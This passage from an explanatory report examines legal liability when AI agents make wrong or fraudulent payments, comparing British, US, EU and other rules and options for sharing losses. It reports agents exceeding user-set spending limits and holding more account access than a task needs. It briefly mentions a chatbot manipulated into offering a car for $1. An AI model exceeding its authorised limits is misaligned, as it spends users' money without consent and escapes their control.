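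2. The bank received valid credentials and could not see any private limits.
3. Someone who chooses a helper should bear the helper's mistakes when others rely on that choice in good faith.
4. The user has therefore authorised, as far as the bank is concerned, whatever the agent pays.

The first step is often true, but giving someone access for a limited purpose does not permit them to do everything the access makes possible. A neighbour who has a key to water the plants, for example, has no permission to sell the sofa. Agents may also get more access than they need. The panel that PYMNTS covered heard that a shopping task could give an agent more access to a bank account than the purchase requires.

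The second step is true when an agent uses its owner's password, but not when the bank has received a scoped token or a mandate with the user's limits. Even when it is true, it shows only that the bank acted reasonably. Under British law, that is a separate question from whether the user consented, and a blameless bank must still refund an unauthorised payment.

If a company's purchasing employee orders the wrong stock, the company normally has to pay the supplier, who had no reason to doubt the order. Older laws on electronic commerce apply similar reasoning to software. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software, but it has no such rule for mistakes their own software makes.

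In 2017 a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange caused automated trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled them, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the trader who profited had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the trader's programmer had known and intended. That test worked because the program followed fixed rules. Nobody programs a language model to make a particular purchase, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court should examine.

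A 2024 United Nations model law is gentler on the user, though it binds nobody until a country adopts it. Under an optional clause, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. A shop that received an order for 400 lamps from a private household would have to ask before shipping them.

All these rules protect an honest party who relied on the software. They support an honest shop's claim to payment much better than they support a bank's refusal to refund money sent to a fraudster.

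The argument for holding users responsible is weakened further because they cannot inspect the agent. An employer can train a bookkeeper and ask why they changed a supplier's bank details. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) points out that the user of an agent cannot examine the model, and that an update may change how it interprets the same instruction. Users can still set a spending limit and a list of approved payees, and it is fair to hold them responsible for those choices. It is much less fair to do so when the agent ignores the limits they set.

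The argument therefore works for ordinary bad purchases within the user's limits, but fails when the agent exceeds a limit that the bank knew about or that the user can prove. For cases in between, Ashfords suggests asking whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority, not just whether the payment passed the technical checks.

If access does not count as authorisation, a dishonest customer could order headphones through an agent, keep them and tell the bank that the agent bought them without permission. Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* warns that British banks may have to refund such claims when they have no evidence that the customer authorised the purchase. US law makes this fraud harder, because a payment does not count as unauthorised if the customer benefited from it. Elsewhere, banks will need better records. Ashfords recommends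 keeping the user's instruction, the agent's permissions at the time, the information the agent relied on and any warnings it encountered.

### Promises from card networks, AI companies and banks

Card networks sort disputes by reason, such as fraud, goods that never arrived, goods that did not match their description and subscriptions that continued after cancellation. These categories do not cover an agent's mistaken order when an honest shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered. American Express has promised to cover some errors by agents. OpenAI has said that wallet users keep their existing card protections, but this gives them no new ground for a dispute.

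AI companies' terms can leave users with little to claim. In 2025 OpenAI's US consumer terms limited the company's total liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under those terms, a subscriber paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240 of a $900 loss, even if the company was at fault. Courts may refuse to enforce such limits against consumers, especially in Britain and the EU.

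Banks are warning customers about outside agents. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call in October 2026 that the bank would block them from customers' accounts because "rogue agents" were too risky (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The bank told Hong that it blocks agents that use customers' banking credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking companies.

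Dimon also urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer", according to RUSI. A customer who gives an agent their login might take on losses that the bank would otherwise have covered. The warning has a basis in US law because of the exception for people the customer has given access to. But a bank cannot shift liability through its own terms, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away their rights. Carelessness alone does not increase a consumer's liability under that law either. In Britain the rules are almost reversed. Sharing access does not automatically make a payment authorised, but a customer who is grossly negligent can lose the refund.

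Banks can avoid much of the dispute by limiting what agents can do. Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets customers place trades through AI assistants, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy, which would let a personal agent identify itself to a company and obtain the customer's permission. Poppy could provide better evidence of what the customer authorized, but it would not determine who pays when an agent exceeds that authority.

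### When the agent makes the false claim

The law is much clearer about selling. If the lamp firm's agent wrongly lists a lamp as suitable for bathrooms, the firm is responsible to its customers and to regulators, even if nobody at the firm read the listing.

In the United States, the claim about the lamp can become a contractual promise, and a buyer who relied on it can sue for breach. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to transactions involving AI agents, according to The Payments Association. The CMA can directly fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking that law. A seller that took reasonable precautions has a defence against criminal charges, but still owes the buyer a lamp that matches its description.

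EU law on misleading commercial practices applies even to an honest mistake in a private message. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Hungarian cable company that had told one customer the wrong end date for his contract. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though the company had not intended to mislead him and no one else was affected. An agent that gives one buyer the wrong return deadline could put its owner in the same position.

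Sellers cannot avoid liability by blaming their software. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline later suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but it follows the same principle as consumer law in Britain, the EU and the US.

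A contract between companies can decide who finally bears the cost, but it does not take away the buyer's rights. The lamp firm might recover money from a supplier whose data sheet was wrong. Meta's proposed advertising terms would have made it harder for advertisers to recover losses from Meta, but a misled customer could still have claimed against the shop.

Customers can't hold a seller to every offer its agent makes. The lamp firm would normally have to honour a 20 per cent discount, because a buyer has no reason to doubt it. But a buyer who knows that an offer is a mistake generally cannot enforce it. The case is especially weak for someone who manipulated the agent into making the offer, as a man did in 2023 when he got a US car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for $1.

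### Where to place the loss

The law firm Pinsent Masons calls for clear rules on who is liable when payments by agents go wrong. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that Britain has no specific guidance on the subject. Legislators have four main options:

| Who pays | What this encourages | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| User | Tight limits and a careful choice of agent | Users cannot inspect or repair the model |
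| Banks | Better fraud detection and checks on recipients | Banks cannot see the user's instructions, and may block agents altogether |
| Merchant | Checks on an agent's permission, and easier returns | An honest shop may have delivered exactly what the agent ordered, and a fake shop will not pay |
| Agent provider | Better defences against manipulation, and limits the model cannot change | Providers would also pay for vague instructions, which could make useful agents too expensive |

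A New York enforcement attorney on the panel PYMNTS covered argued that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This is the most promising of the four options for such losses, because only the provider can fix a weakness for all its users. It also avoids part of the objection about cost, since a provider would not pay for a disappointing purchase that followed the user's instructions.

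A provider may have a reason to prevent fraud even if it bears only part of the loss. Suppose a provider's agents make 10 million payments a year, and one in 10,000 sends £900 to a fraudster. The total loss is £900,000 a year. If a better check on bank details costs £100,000 a year and prevents half of these frauds, it saves £450,000. A provider that bears none of the loss gains nothing directly from the check, but one that bears a quarter saves £112,500, which is more than the check costs.

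Sharing losses this way would build on existing rules. The Payment Systems Regulator makes the fraudster's bank pay half of each reimbursement because that bank provides the account and can do more to detect fraud. British law also makes merchants or their banks compensate the customer's bank if they do not accept a required identity check. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to agents. A provider would pay if its agent exceeded a recorded limit, a bank would pay if it ignored a limit it had received, and a user would bear the cost of an unwise purchase within the limits they had set.

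Hogan Lovells also argues that new legislation may be needed to divide losses more fairly among consumers, merchants and financial institutions. Ashfords warns that few users will trust agents if they bear every loss from a technically permitted payment, and that useful services may become uneconomic if providers pay for every unexpected result. It also expects the companies involved to describe themselves in their contracts as mere intermediaries, which could leave the user with nobody to claim from.

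Making providers pay may also leave some losses uncovered. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer may have no provider to claim from, and a small provider could go bankrupt after one widespread attack. Compulsory insurance could cover claims against a bankrupt provider. Where there is no provider, legislators would have to choose between leaving the loss with the user and making banks refund payments by software the banks did not approve.
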